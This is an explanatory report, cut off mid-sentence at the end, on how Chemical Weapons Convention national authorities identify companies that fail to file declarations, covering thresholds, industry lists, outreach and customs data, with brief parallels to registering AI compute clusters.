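# How national authorities find companies that fail to file chemical weapons declarations, and how a regulator could find unregistered AI compute clusters

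## Who owes a declaration, and why some companies never file

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty, in force since 1997, that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also covers ordinary industry, because some of the chemicals used to make these weapons are also used to make pesticides, inks and plastics. Every year, each member state must report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague on the civilian plants on its territory that handle certain chemicals above certain amounts. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, check the reports and inspect some of the plants.

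Governments do not run most of these plants and cannot directly see what they produce. They depend on companies to file declarations, and some companies never do. A regulator with a register of large AI clusters (sets of AI chips networked to work on one task, usually at one site) would depend on operators in much the same way. Such registers are still mostly proposals, but governments have been dealing with the chemical version of the problem for nearly thirty years.

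### From the plant to The Hague

A company reports to its national authority, the government office that every member state must set up or designate, and the national authority reports to the OPCW. States may organise this office as they like, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019). The UK government says its authority gathers information about certain toxic chemicals from companies, universities and other bodies, and declares it to the OPCW.

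In Britain, the authority serves a legal notice on the company, which then fills in an electronic form for the site. If the site makes unlisted organic chemicals, the form asks for product groups, the number of plants and a production range. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), the form comes with the site's name and address and the names of its owner and operator already filled in, and failing to return it without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The authority can fill in those details only for a site it already knows about.

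The national authority has 90 days from the end of the calendar year to send the OPCW its declarations for that year. It must also declare the activities planned at plants that handle listed chemicals 60 days before the year begins. If a plant later adds an activity, the authority must report it five days before the activity starts. These deadlines appear in the OPCW's manual for national authorities, the *Declarations Handbook 2013* (third revision, January 2022).

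The OPCW's routine inspections go to sites that states have declared. It makes initial and repeat inspections each year, according to the UK government (2016). Plants making chemicals that are on no list must also file, because the requirement serves to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or their precursors, as the US government wrote in the Federal Register (1999). A plant that makes harmless solvents, for example, has reactors and chemists that could make other chemicals. In India, plants making unlisted chemicals accounted for 602 of the 680 declared sites that the national authority, NACWC, recorded for 2023.

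### The amounts that count

The Convention sorts its listed chemicals into three schedules by the risk they pose and the extent of their civilian use. Schedule 1 holds the substances closest to weapons, which states may permit only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so few commercial manufacturers handle them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider civilian uses, such as triethanolamine, which is on Schedule 3. A further category, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), covers plant sites that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk. The OPCW Handbook gives the following thresholds for a plant site, meaning one or more plants under a single operational control.

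| Chemical | Activity that counts | More than | Years that count | Low-concentration cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | Any of the previous three, or expected next year | 1% |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | Any of the previous three, or expected next year | 1% |
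| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | Any of the previous three, or expected next year | 30% |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | Previous year, or expected next year | 30% |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes in total across the site | Previous year only | None |
| Unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant | Previous year only | None |

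In the table, production means forming a chemical by reaction, processing means physical work such as purifying or formulating it, and consumption means converting it into another chemical. A pesticide company that buys an unlisted active ingredient and blends it has not produced a chemical, so it does not owe a declaration as an OCPF. If the ingredient were a Schedule 2 chemical, the same blending would count as processing and could trigger a declaration at as little as one kilogram.

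A discrete organic chemical is almost any carbon compound that has its own name and structure. The definition omits the oxides and sulfides of carbon and metal carbonates, and member states have agreed to leave out polymers and compounds of only carbon and a metal. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are also exempt. Most of these exclusions have exceptions. A polymer factory may still owe a declaration if it makes the monomer, the building block of the polymer, on site. A hydrocarbon producer that starts synthesising one other organic chemical loses its exemption and must then count the hydrocarbons towards the 200-tonne threshold. Sodium cyanide counts as a discrete organic chemical, although chemists generally class it as inorganic.

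A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical owes no plant declaration, though the state still includes the site's trade in the national totals it reports. Repackaging does not count as processing. A site handling mixtures that contain between 1 and 10 per cent of a part A chemical is also exempt if its annual quantity is under 10 kg for a chemical marked with an asterisk, or under 1 tonne for the others.

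National rules do not always match the Handbook. According to the OPCW, the Convention has no low-concentration exemption for unlisted organic chemicals, but the UK government gives companies a 5 per cent cut-off. British guidance also excludes chemicals made biologically, so companies count ethanol made from ethene but not ethanol made by fermentation.

The thresholds for inspection are higher than those for declaration, so inspectors may visit only some of the declared plants. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the level at which the OPCW may inspect is ten times the declaration amount (UK government, 2025). For Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, the inspection level is 200 tonnes a year, according to NACWC.

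A firm can cross the declaration threshold without changing its business. Suppose a small firm makes esters for perfumes, none of them scheduled chemicals and none containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. In 2024 it makes 150 tonnes, and no declaration is due. In 2025 a customer orders more, and the firm makes 230 tonnes in the same reactors with the same staff. Its state must then declare the site to the OPCW by the end of March 2026. The firm had no duty to warn anyone beforehand, because advance declarations apply only to plants with scheduled chemicals. If output falls to 180 tonnes in 2026, the site drops back below the threshold. If 40 of the original 150 tonnes had been a single sulfur compound from one plant, the state would have had to declare the site from the start.

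Even the layout of a site can affect whether a company owes a declaration. Under the OPCW's counting rules, a firm that makes 110 tonnes of one organic chemical and converts it into 120 tonnes of another within a single plant counts only the 120 tonnes of final product. If it makes the first chemical in a separate plant on the same site, it must count both, for a total of 230 tonnes.

### Who has to look

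The Convention prescribes no method for finding a firm like this. In March 2002 the Secretariat's legal office drew up a checklist for member states without chemical weapons, at the request of participants in a regional seminar. The OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (S/299/2002) gives, as the fourth task, identifying the companies and facilities that the reporting duties will affect. These include those that trade in, produce, process or consume scheduled chemicals, and those that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

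The checklist places the search for chemical companies before the Convention takes effect for the state. That order is sensible because initial declarations are due within 30 days of that date, and a government that started looking only then would have to canvass an entire industry in that time. The checklist cites the relevant treaty article for most tasks, but it cites none for this one. It also doesn't explain how to carry out the search, though a state with questions could telephone the head of the Declarations Branch.

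The OPCW's later guidance is more detailed, but it still leaves the choice of means to each state. Its 2019 framework separates obligations from best practices. States must submit declarations and adopt the measures needed to control declarable activities. The best practices include using "all available data to identify declarable activities", reaching out to industry and analysing trade flows. Member states took a similar position on national totals for scheduled chemicals. Their 2002 and 2008 decisions, which the OPCW summarises in the Handbook, govern how a state reports its data but expressly do not prescribe how it collects them.

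The treaty lets a state that has administrative difficulty compiling its list of OCPFs ask the Secretariat for help, and the two then settle any question about the list's completeness by consultation. But officials in The Hague probably know nothing about a country's small chemical firms that its own government could not find out. In practice, the state must work out for itself how to produce the complete list it owes.

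### Why a company does not file

Some companies don't file because they have never heard of the rule. The OPCW Handbook lists lack of awareness among traders and industry as one reason import and export declarations fail to match. According to the OPCW (2019), ways of raising awareness have been one of three broad themes at annual meetings of national authorities and the chemical industry. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers a handbook that helps companies work out whether they must declare their chemical. Such material helps only the companies that read it. To reach the others, an authority needs a candidate list of firms that may owe a declaration, drawn from sources outside its own treaty files. It can then write to each firm on the list.

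A letter helps less when a company knows the rule but has misunderstood its own product, because the company will answer in good faith that it makes nothing declarable. The Handbook describes many misunderstandings that could lead to this answer. Some plant staff have believed that hydrocarbons and explosives are not discrete organic chemicals, and others have treated compounds of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine as a separate class and left them out of the site total. Intermediates are probably another source of error, because a scheduled chemical that forms and is used up within a manufacturing sequence can count as production even if the plant never isolates it.

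In most documented classification errors for OCPFs, companies declared sites that they did not need to declare. The OPCW attributes a large proportion of its unnecessary OCPF inspections to such mistakes. These records are probably weak evidence of which error is more common, because inspectors discover a wrongly declared plant when they visit it, while a plant wrongly left off the list gets no routine visit. An authority is more likely to catch misclassified products if it asks each company what it makes and how much, by CAS number (the registry number that identifies one chemical substance), and has its own chemists apply the definitions. It can check the answers against product registers and customs entries.

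The perfume firm in the example belongs to neither group. A survey in early 2025 would have correctly cleared it, but that result would have been out of date a year later. This problem keeps recurring because chemical production and trade grow every year, according to an OPCW official speaking at a training course (OPCW, 2022). The Handbook also describes Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants that authorities identified only after several years of operation. States should then correct the declarations for all the earlier years as far as records allow, but many submit only the latest one, and inspectors sometimes discover the longer history on their first visit. To find plants that have newly crossed a threshold, an authority needs annual quantity figures, and it has good reason to keep firms just below the threshold on its candidate list.

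Several states send nothing for a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site that has fallen below its declaration threshold, so the Secretariat cannot tell whether activity has dropped or someone forgot to file. The OPCW therefore strongly recommends that states at least list the sites it would expect them to declare but that are now below the threshold.

The remaining companies know they should file and decide not to. They might want to avoid inspectors, protect a process from competitors or, in the worst case, hide work on a weapon. The Handbook's sections on common problems with Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF declarations cover misunderstanding, lateness and poor data, but not deliberate failure to file. Outreach will not work on these companies, and they can lie on a questionnaire. The authority needs records that somebody else keeps, such as customs entries or supplier invoices, and ultimately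 the legal power to demand documents or enter the site.

In each of these cases, the authority has no declaration on file, and it usually learns why only after someone has found the plant. It therefore cannot tailor its search to the cause, and if it relies on outreach alone, it will tend to find the companies that were already willing to file.

### When the government is the one hiding the site

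The discussion so far assumes a government that wants to find the plant, but some governments know where a site is and hide it from the other member states. The Convention addresses this with a separate set of declarations. On joining, each state must declare whether it possesses chemical weapons and whether it has had a facility for producing them at any time since 1 January 1946. For each such facility, the treaty text in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* requires the names of the owners and operators since that date, the precise location down to the building, and the production capacity. A state may have lost track of an old site, but it has this information for a recent one or can easily get it, so better industry lists would not fix the omission of a recent site from its declaration.

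A national authority looking for an unknown company can use its own country's tax files, customs data and courts. Other states have none of these powers over a government that is hiding something, so they have to rely on what they can observe from outside, their own trade records, and the treaty's procedure for challenge inspections. Under India's implementing Act, published by Indian Kanoon, a challenge inspection can go to any location, while a routine inspection goes to a declared facility.

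It can be hard for the OPCW in The Hague to tell whether a government doesn't know about a site or is concealing it, because the site is missing from the list either way. A government may also fall somewhere between the two if it finds it convenient not to search very hard. Trade data is one of the few sources that can help with both problems, because the exporting and importing states each declare their side of a shipment and neither controls the other's figures.

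The same division would apply to an AI register. A regulator that suspected there was an unregistered cluster in its own country could demand a power company's customer records, if the law allowed. A foreign government with the same suspicion would have no power to demand those records and would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and whatever inspection rights a treaty gave it.

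## Industry lists and outreach to companies

A national authority looking for unknown plants in its own country usually starts with lists of companies that others have compiled. Most of these companies will have nothing to declare. The US chemical industry had over 12,000 plants in 2006, of which about 600 had declared, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a set of questions and answers for companies. That is roughly one plant in twenty, and only about 75 of the 600 handled scheduled chemicals. An authority can't send a chemist to every plant when so few have anything to declare, so it needs inexpensive ways to shorten the list and question companies.

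The best practices in the OPCW's 2019 framework cover several parts of such a search but do not arrange them into a procedure. An authority that turned them into one would gather lists, merge them, remove the firms that clearly have nothing to declare, and contact the rest. It would then record the answers, follow up with firms that had not replied, and repeat the process the next year.

### From several lists to one

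Other bodies compile these lists for their own purposes, so each list has gaps.

| List | What it usually records | Firms it tends to catch | Firms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association members | Company name, contact person, sometimes product lines | Large, long-established manufacturers | Small firms that don't join, and users of chemicals in other industries |
| Company and tax registers | Legal name, registered address, activity code, turnover | Nearly every lawful business | Firms whose activity code is wrong, or that make chemicals only as a sideline |
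| Environmental and safety permits | Site address, process, capacity or hazardous stock | Plants with large reactors, emissions or storage tanks | Sites below the permit threshold, and sites with less hazardous materials |
| Chemical product registers | Substance, CAS number, quantity band, registrant | Makers and importers of individual substances | Firms that buy from a domestic supplier, and makers of exempt substances |

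The perfume-ester firm from the earlier example could easily belong to no association. The company register would include it, but perhaps as a maker of perfume ingredients, and an authority that searched only for basic organic chemicals would then miss it. In the European Union, an environmental permit would be a better lead, because industrial-scale production of organic chemicals, including esters, requires one. The EU's chemical register would supply CAS numbers, since companies must register each substance they make or import at one tonne a year or more. But the register records quantities in bands, one of which runs from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. If the firm made a single ester, its entry would look the same whether it made 150 tonnes, which it would not have to declare, or 230 tonnes, which it would.

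Merging the lists is awkward because their entries represent different things. A tax register has an entry for each legal entity, a permit file has one for each site, and a product register has one for each substance. Declarations are filed for each site, so a large company may have to file several. If a clerk treats every repeated company name as a duplicate, he will remove the company's second plant from the candidate list. Matching on street address as well as company number avoids most of these mistakes, although several firms can share one chemical park. The authority should also record which lists each site came from, because it can later use the overlaps to help estimate how many sites are missing from all the lists.

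The next step is to screen sites by process and product. For unlisted organic chemicals, the authority needs to know whether a site synthesises anything. If the site does not, the authority can remove it from that part of the list. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the authority must also ask what the site buys.

Checking CAS numbers speeds up the work, but there are many of them. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, describes an OPCW database of more than 1,400 scheduled chemicals that had appeared in declarations, plus 28,000 more that had CAS numbers by January 2009. Some entries in the schedules cover whole chemical families, so an authority can't rely on a short list of well-known substances.

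The screen should probably be loose, because a firm that the authority wrongly excludes may go unnoticed for years, while including one by mistake means sending a letter and taking up some of the firm's time.

### Small firms and firms in other industries

Small firms outside the associations can still appear in company registers and permit files. Missing the smallest producers of unlisted organic chemicals matters less, because the 200-tonne threshold exempts most of them. Schedule 2 is harder because its much lower thresholds can cover a workshop that handles a few drums a year, which may need no environmental permit and have too little turnover to stand out.

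Companies in other industries that use chemicals may be even harder to find, because nobody looking for chemical companies thinks of them. For example, some flame retardants for polyester fabric are methylphosphonates, which fall under Schedule 2. A textile mill that treats cloth with more than a tonne of one in a year may have to file a declaration. But the mill has a textile activity code, and if it belongs to an industry association, it is a textile one. Its staff may know the flame retardant only by a brand name.

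The mill's supplier knows who is buying. In its framework, the OPCW suggests encouraging chemical companies to tell their customers about the Convention if those customers might have to declare under it. The authority can also get customers' names from declarations. In its guidance for the online declaration system, the UK government asks sites to enter details of their chemical sources and customers. The guidance does not describe this as a search method, but an authority could contact each customer, ask what it does with the chemical, and so trace the chemical to users outside the chemical industry. This works only if someone in the supply chain has already filed a declaration or the chemical appears in import records.

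Britain also collects information from firms well below the plant thresholds. It sets no minimum quantity for the Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 activity counted in its national totals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 253 organisations reported activity for these totals, while only nine filed Schedule 2 declarations and none filed for Schedule 3. If a smaller user grows, the authority already has its name and last year's figures. But the totals exclude unlisted organic chemicals, so the perfume firm at 150 tonnes would not appear in them.

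### How authorities contact companies

In 2006 the UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority sent out declaration forms and guidance notes electronically, provided paper copies on request, and put the forms on its website, according to the UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007). The authority's current guidance for Schedule 2 sites, *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025), includes a flow chart for working out whether a declaration is due. New users can create an account on the online system in a few minutes. The authority warns companies that knowingly giving false information on a declaration form is an offence.

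The UK authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. This is probably closer to a list of regular filers than a survey of the industry. The numbers of organisations filing in each category in 2025 add up to 329, and some may have filed in more than one. If the authority were checking many of the 350 for the first time, a larger share would probably have nothing to report. The annual report doesn't explain how a new organisation gets onto the list.

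The US approach in 2006 relied more on companies asking for help. A firm unsure about its product could call the Bureau of Industry and Security, where a specialist would help it work out whether the chemical was scheduled or counted as an unlisted organic chemical. The bureau also helped companies find the latitude and longitude that the form required, and ran an outreach programme to teach industry about its obligations. The document gives no figures for the companies contacted or the new declarations that resulted.

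Australia's authority is the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). In 2020–21 it continued to strengthen its contacts with industry, researchers and traders, including through associations, according to *Output 1.5*, the part of its annual reporting that covers the Convention. *Output 1.5* too gives no count of firms contacted. ASNO also belongs to a network of Australian regulators that includes the agencies for industrial chemicals, pesticides, medicines and workplace safety. Agencies of this kind keep product registers and permit files. The network exists to improve regulatory science, and ASNO mentions exchanges of information but not of company lists, though an authority with such contacts would at least know which agencies to ask for them.

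India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention publishes a question-and-answer guide that sets out the chemicals and plant sites companies must declare. Its downloads page for the chemical industry has a handbook for manufacturers and traders, as well as lists of scheduled chemicals that companies can search by name, CAS number or schedule. Including traders makes sense because they may know of buyers that aren't on any list of manufacturers.

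Seminars and site visits allow a longer conversation. The OPCW's framework recommends holding national awareness events and visiting sites to share expertise and help with declarations. In the United States, the bureau offered such visits before international inspections, so they went to companies that had already declared. These visits could help companies improve their declarations, but would rarely reveal that one was missing. Visits to undeclared sites are more useful for finding non-declarers, because a visiting chemist can ask about an intermediate that the company never thought to mention on a questionnaire.

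The prospect of an inspection can lead a company to check its own records. Before an OPCW inspection in May 2021, a declared laboratory in the Australian state of Victoria discovered that its 2020 report had left out one chemical. The laboratory blamed a record-keeping lapse during a sudden Covid lockdown and amended its declarations. It was already under close supervision, however, and a company that expects no inspection has less reason to check.

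### Keeping track of the answers

A "nothing to declare" reply is useful only if the authority knows what it was based on, so the authority should record the products, the quantities, the year and the person who answered. It can then decide which firms to ask again next year and which to leave until their business changes. The OPCW recommends keeping contacts for declared facilities, but to plan these follow-ups the authority also needs to keep contacts for the firms it has cleared.

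These records depend on ordinary office systems. ASNO reported in 2020–21 that its chemical database and online portal were no longer fit for purpose and that attempts to replace them had failed that year. It still met its obligations to the OPCW on time. Australia declared 37 facilities for 2020, and a country with far more would probably find a failing database harder to work around.

A firm may not reply to the authority's letter because it has closed or moved, or because the letter went to an accountant who threw it away. A few firms may be hoping the authority will give up. The authority can resolve many of the innocent cases with little effort by telephoning the firm or checking the company register, and can then send the remaining firms a legal demand or visit their addresses. If it drops every firm that doesn't reply, it will lose track of those with something to hide as well as removing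 those that no longer exist.

### The 2006 compliance handbook

The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme for Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (December 2006) is the most detailed attempt to help companies check for themselves whether they must file declarations. It is a handbook for chemical plants and traders in any member state. A company first asks whether it handles a scheduled or unlisted organic chemical, then whether the convention's rules cover what it does with the chemical, and finally whether the quantity and concentration exceed the limits. A one-page decision chart shows these steps. Later sections cover mixtures, record-keeping and staff training, and the handbook includes a sample policy statement.

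Identifying the chemical takes five steps:

1. List every chemical on the site, with its name, CAS number and formula or structure. Warehouse receipts, inventories and safety data sheets can supply most of this.
2. Compare each CAS number with two tables of individual scheduled chemicals.
3. If there is no match, check whether the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur, fluorine, arsenic or nitrogen.
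4. If it does, compare its structure with the scheduled families that contain those elements.
5. If it belongs to none of them, check whether it counts as an unlisted discrete organic chemical or falls under an exemption.

A worked example in the handbook shows why the CAS check is not enough. Methylphosphonic acid has the number 993-13-5, which appears in neither table, so a company that stopped at step two would wrongly conclude that the chemical was not scheduled. The molecule has a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl group and to no other carbon, which puts it in a Schedule 2 family. The reader has to recognise this from the structure, so the handbook says that whoever does the check should know basic chemistry or have access to someone who does. A large manufacturer can easily meet that condition, but the textile mill may not employ a chemist.

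Parts of the handbook could also mislead companies. It advises them that they can generally concentrate on organic compounds, but Schedule 3 includes inorganic chemicals such as phosphorus trichloride and thionyl chloride. A company that took the advice literally could discard these before comparing any numbers. The handbook also prints two different CAS numbers for amiton, a Schedule 2 chemical. In one table, an automatic replacement of the abbreviation "DOC" seems to have changed the name of the nerve-agent family that includes tabun to "phosphoramidiscrete organic chemicalyanidates". A chemist would work out the intended name, but someone matching names from a warehouse list would not.

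Guidance of this kind also goes out of date. Australia added four Schedule 1 chemicals or chemical families to its regulations in June 2020, according to ASNO, and a company still using the 2006 lists would not find them. Few commercial firms handle Schedule 1 chemicals, so the practical effect is probably small. National rules can also differ, and the handbook refers companies to their own authority and provides contact details.

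### What the national figures reveal

Successful outreach should bring in companies that had not declared before. The UK and Indian figures below show how many organisations or sites declared, but not how many did so for the first time.

| | 2007 | 2010 | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals | 125 | 106 | 100 | 71 |
| UK organisations reporting for national totals of scheduled chemicals | 256 | 193 | 289 | 257 |
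| Indian plant sites declaring unlisted organic chemicals | 360 | 532 | 522 | 602 |

NACWC's count of sites in India rose by 172 in the three years to 2010 and by 70 in the next thirteen. The slowdown would fit an authority working through a backlog of undeclared plants, finding many at first and fewer later. A burst of factory building or a change in how India counted sites could also produce this pattern, and NACWC gives no explanation with its figures.

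The UK's counts of smaller users of scheduled chemicals are just as hard to interpret. The number fell from 285 in 2006 to 193 in 2010, then rose to 289 in 2012. The rise alone might suggest successful outreach, but given the earlier fall, the authority may instead have lost track of these firms and found them again, or changed its reporting rules twice. The annual report does not give the reason. The number of organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals has fallen from 153 to 66 since 1998, and the total does not show how many closed or failed to file.

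All these totals are net figures, so they don't show how many plants were added or removed. If ten plants close and an authority finds seven new ones, the total falls by three and the search looks like a failure. Australia's permit figures are a little more informative because they separate new permits from renewals. In 2020–21, ASNO issued one new permit to a facility handling scheduled chemicals, for consuming a Schedule 1 chemical, and reissued nine. But a new permit doesn't necessarily mean that the authority found somebody who had failed to file, because it may go to a new laboratory that applied right away.

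The US figure of about 600 counts facilities that had declared, although the Bureau of Industry and Security gave it in answer to a question about the total number of *declarable* facilities. The two numbers are equal only if every company that owed a declaration had filed one. To judge its outreach, an authority would need to record how many first-time declarers it found each year, how long each had been over the threshold, and which list or contact led the authority to it. None of the British, Australian, Indian or American figures here break down first-time declarers in this way.

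### Help from the OPCW

In 2020, OPCW staff helped states that struggled to identify declarable activities, collect data or prepare declarations, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2021). They held one-to-one consultations with national authorities and trained the authorities' staff. The report does not say how many states received help or whether those states found any plants as a result.

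Because of the pandemic, the year's group events took place online. They included regional meetings, a course for South East Asian authorities on their industry declarations and a basic course for Latin America and the Caribbean. The OPCW normally also brings authorities together with industry. A state that wants to take part in the annual meeting of the two groups must nominate one person from its national authority and one from its chemical industry, and the OPCW has encouraged states to send people who have not attended before. The International Council of Chemical Associations, the industry's global body, supplies speakers. A national authority can make a useful contact in its country's main trade association at such a meeting, but this does not make it easier to reach companies outside the association.

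The framework also suggests a twinning programme, in which two authorities share lessons and working tools. This could help a small authority more than another general course would, since a neighbour with a similar industry can share its questionnaire and describe the mistakes companies tend to make when filling it in.

The OPCW has a similar problem identifying states that should have filed declarations but didn't. In 2020 it emailed states that had missed the deadline and that it expected to file because they had done so in earlier rounds. This method would miss a state that had never declared any plants. For 2019, 85 states declared facilities or activities and another 11 said they had nothing to declare, while about half of the treaty's 193 members submitted neither kind of declaration. Those states may well have had nothing to report, since nil declarations are voluntary, but the OPCW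 cannot tell from their silence whether they searched for anything to declare.

### When companies do not recognise themselves

The outreach methods above all depend to some degree on a company noticing that the rules apply to it and answering truthfully. Websites and telephone lines only help companies that seek them out. A questionnaire also reaches firms that haven't asked for it, but the person filling it in may not know that a flame retardant is on a weapons treaty's list. This problem is much smaller if the authority's own chemists classify the products, but a company can still lie.

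US states have had to deal with a similar problem under a different law, which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they hold so that emergency services can prepare. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions* has one section on outreach to inform facilities of their duties and another on identifying new facilities and non-filers. Chemical weapons authorities would do well to separate the two tasks in the same way, because a well-attended seminar can still miss the company that most needed to be there, and an authority could not tell this from attendance figures.

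The case for outreach is that it is cheap and most companies have no reason to hide. The Bureau of Industry and Security told US firms that it recognised they were engaged in legitimate commerce "and NOT in the CW [chemical weapons] business". For an honest firm, declaring unlisted organic chemicals is a small task, and the US version required only production ranges and information about the site. A letter explaining the duty may be enough. Even at the US ratio of twenty plants to each one that declared, writing to all of them would cost far less than inspecting them, though none of the authorities gives a figure for its outreach costs.

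The evidence doesn't show whether unaware firms are the largest group of non-declarers. The OPCW names lack of awareness as one cause of mismatched trade declarations, but it does not rank the causes or count the plants behind them. India's early rise is consistent with outreach gradually reaching a large group of unaware firms, but also with other explanations. Counting the reasons given by companies that outreach has found would not help much, because a firm that comes forward after a letter is likely to be one that didn't know it had to declare. A better test would be to check a random sample of firms that had said "nothing to declare" or had not replied, using site visits and records that the companies do not control.

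## Customs and trade data

A company doesn't fully control its customs records. The importer or its agent fills in the entry and may make mistakes or lie, but customs officers can inspect the goods, and the exporting country has its own record of the shipment. Customs entries can lead a national authority to a company that belongs to no chemical association and has never answered a letter.

### From a shipment to a company name

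A customs entry usually gives the importer's name, the weight, the country the goods came from, a short description and an HS code. The code comes from the Harmonized System, maintained by the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body of customs administrations. The first six digits mean the same thing in every country that uses the system, and countries can add digits of their own.

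If the law lets customs share its data, the authority asks for a year's entries under every code that might include a scheduled chemical. Its chemists use the descriptions to work out what each shipment contained, find the CAS number and look it up in the schedules. The authority then adds up the quantities for each importer and compares the importers' names with its list of declarers. It asks any importer missing from that list what it did with the chemical.

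The authority could use customs data to find the textile mill from the previous section. One methylphosphonate flame retardant (CAS 41203-81-0) has its own six-digit code, 2931.47, in the 2022 edition of the Harmonized System. Suppose customs finds that two companies imported goods under this code last year. One files declarations every year, but the other is a mill that imported six tonnes and that the authority has never heard of. The mill's import would be recorded even if its staff knew nothing about the Convention, because somebody had to enter a code to get the goods through customs.

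The OPCW publishes tools for the matching step. Its *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2022) lists the names, CAS numbers and HS codes of 49 Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, and includes a table linking the 2017 codes to those that took effect in January 2022. An authority that kept searching for the old codes could miss a chemical whose code had changed. The OPCW chose the 49 from declarations that states submitted between 1997 and 2014, so the list might omit chemicals that companies trade but seldom declare.

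For less common substances, the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022) covers up to 35,849 scheduled chemicals. An older brochure, the OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals (Sorted by CAS)* (2009), also describes each chemical's industrial uses. Sulfur monochloride, for example, is used to make rubber additives, dyes, pesticides and lubricant additives. An officer who knows this will be less surprised when a rubber company imports it, and can look for other rubber companies that might be buying it from a trader.

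### Why the match is imperfect

Some scheduled chemicals share a customs code. Ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine are separate Schedule 3 entries, but both have the international code 2922.17, according to the OPCW Handbook. The authority can still use the code to find an importer of a scheduled chemical, but not to determine which of the two was imported. Codes for "other" compounds are less useful because they can group a scheduled chemical with many harmless ones, so the authority then has to rely on the written description.

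Countries can reduce this problem by asking for more detail than the international code provides. Singapore's National Environment Agency, in *Chemicals Classified Under HS Codes Controlled by PCD(HS)* (2023), lists controlled chemicals for TradeNet, the country's electronic trade declaration system. Each chemical has an eight-digit customs code, a product code and a CAS number. The flame retardant in the example appears under 29314700 with the product code PCDCPH116. If the trader enters the right product code, the authority can identify the substance without guessing from the description.

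However, the trader may not know the right code. The WCO's *Materials for the classification of chemical products* warns that the Harmonized System Committee has not officially decided the codes of some listed substances. The document refers doubtful cases to the customs administration concerned, so two countries could reasonably classify the same product under different codes.

Mixtures can also be missed because they may have their own CAS numbers. One commonly traded flame retardant, 170836-68-7, combines two Schedule 2 chemicals, 41203-81-0 and 42595-45-9. The OPCW Handbook notes that some states declare the mixture while others declare one or both components. An authority that searched only for the components would miss an entry under the mixture's number. Brand names can also mislead. The Amgard range includes both Amgard 1045, which contains Schedule 2 chemicals, and Amgard TOF, which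 contains none. If the customs description gives only the brand, the authority probably needs the supplier's safety data sheet.

The Handbook also describes results that should make an authority suspect an error. Companies do not trade Schedule 2 part A chemicals in declarable quantities, so a large recorded import of one may have the wrong code. The authority should have customs check the chemical with the importer before drawing conclusions. If the entry is correct, it is a much more serious lead than an import of flame retardant.

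Even a perfect chemical match may not lead directly to a plant, because the company named on the customs entry may be a trader that resells the chemical without opening the container. The authority then needs the trader's sales records to find the users. Similarly, customs records of AI chips might identify a distributor rather than the site where the chips end up.

### What customs and chemical authorities have done about it

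The WCO recommended that national authorities have customs codes to help them identify scheduled chemicals. In line with that recommendation, the OPCW's Handbook on Chemicals now gives codes for all scheduled chemicals, according to the Madhya Pradesh government's *Reference Guidelines on Chemicals*. A chemist can look up the code for a substance, and a customs officer who finds a suspicious code can look up the scheduled chemicals it might cover.

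The WCO also has a list of strategic chemicals. Costanzi Research's *Synoptic Table of CW-control lists* (2022) shows that list alongside the Convention's schedules and several export-control lists. Customs officers may use any of these, so a national authority should make sure the officers can tell which chemicals are relevant to its declarations.

In 2008 the Convention's member states adopted guidelines on reporting trade because they had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export", according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under these guidelines, the importing state reports the country that dispatched the chemical, and the exporting state reports the final destination. Neither should report countries that the shipment only passed through. The guidelines also recommend that states declare physical movements of scheduled chemicals whatever customs procedure applies. This matters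 for free zones, where a chemical can enter and leave a country without going through ordinary customs procedures.

The OPCW lists stronger control of cross-border transfers among the areas in which its staff assist member states. It also brings national authorities together to compare methods, as it did at an October 2024 workshop in Madrid on resolving mismatches in trade declarations (OPCW 2025). The 28 participants came from 16 countries, which were either in the OPCW's Western European and Others Group or among the group's trading partners in Eastern Europe. Two authorities can resolve a mismatch much faster if their staff know each other, though a trader's country that was not represented would gain little from the workshop.

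### Permits and traders' declarations

A customs entry records a shipment that has already reached the border. If a company needs a permit first, the authority can learn its name earlier and ask what the chemical is for. Comparing permit applicants with the companies that filed declarations can reveal traders that have not filed. The OPCW Handbook recommends making this comparison before the state submits its annual figures.

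Guyana's procedure shows how customs software can enforce a permit. It covers hazardous chemicals in general and was not designed for the Convention, but an authority could use the same mechanism for scheduled chemicals. Since 18 January 2021, importers and licensed customs brokers have needed approval from the country's Environmental Protection Agency for listed products, according to the Guyana Revenue Authority. The procedure works as follows:

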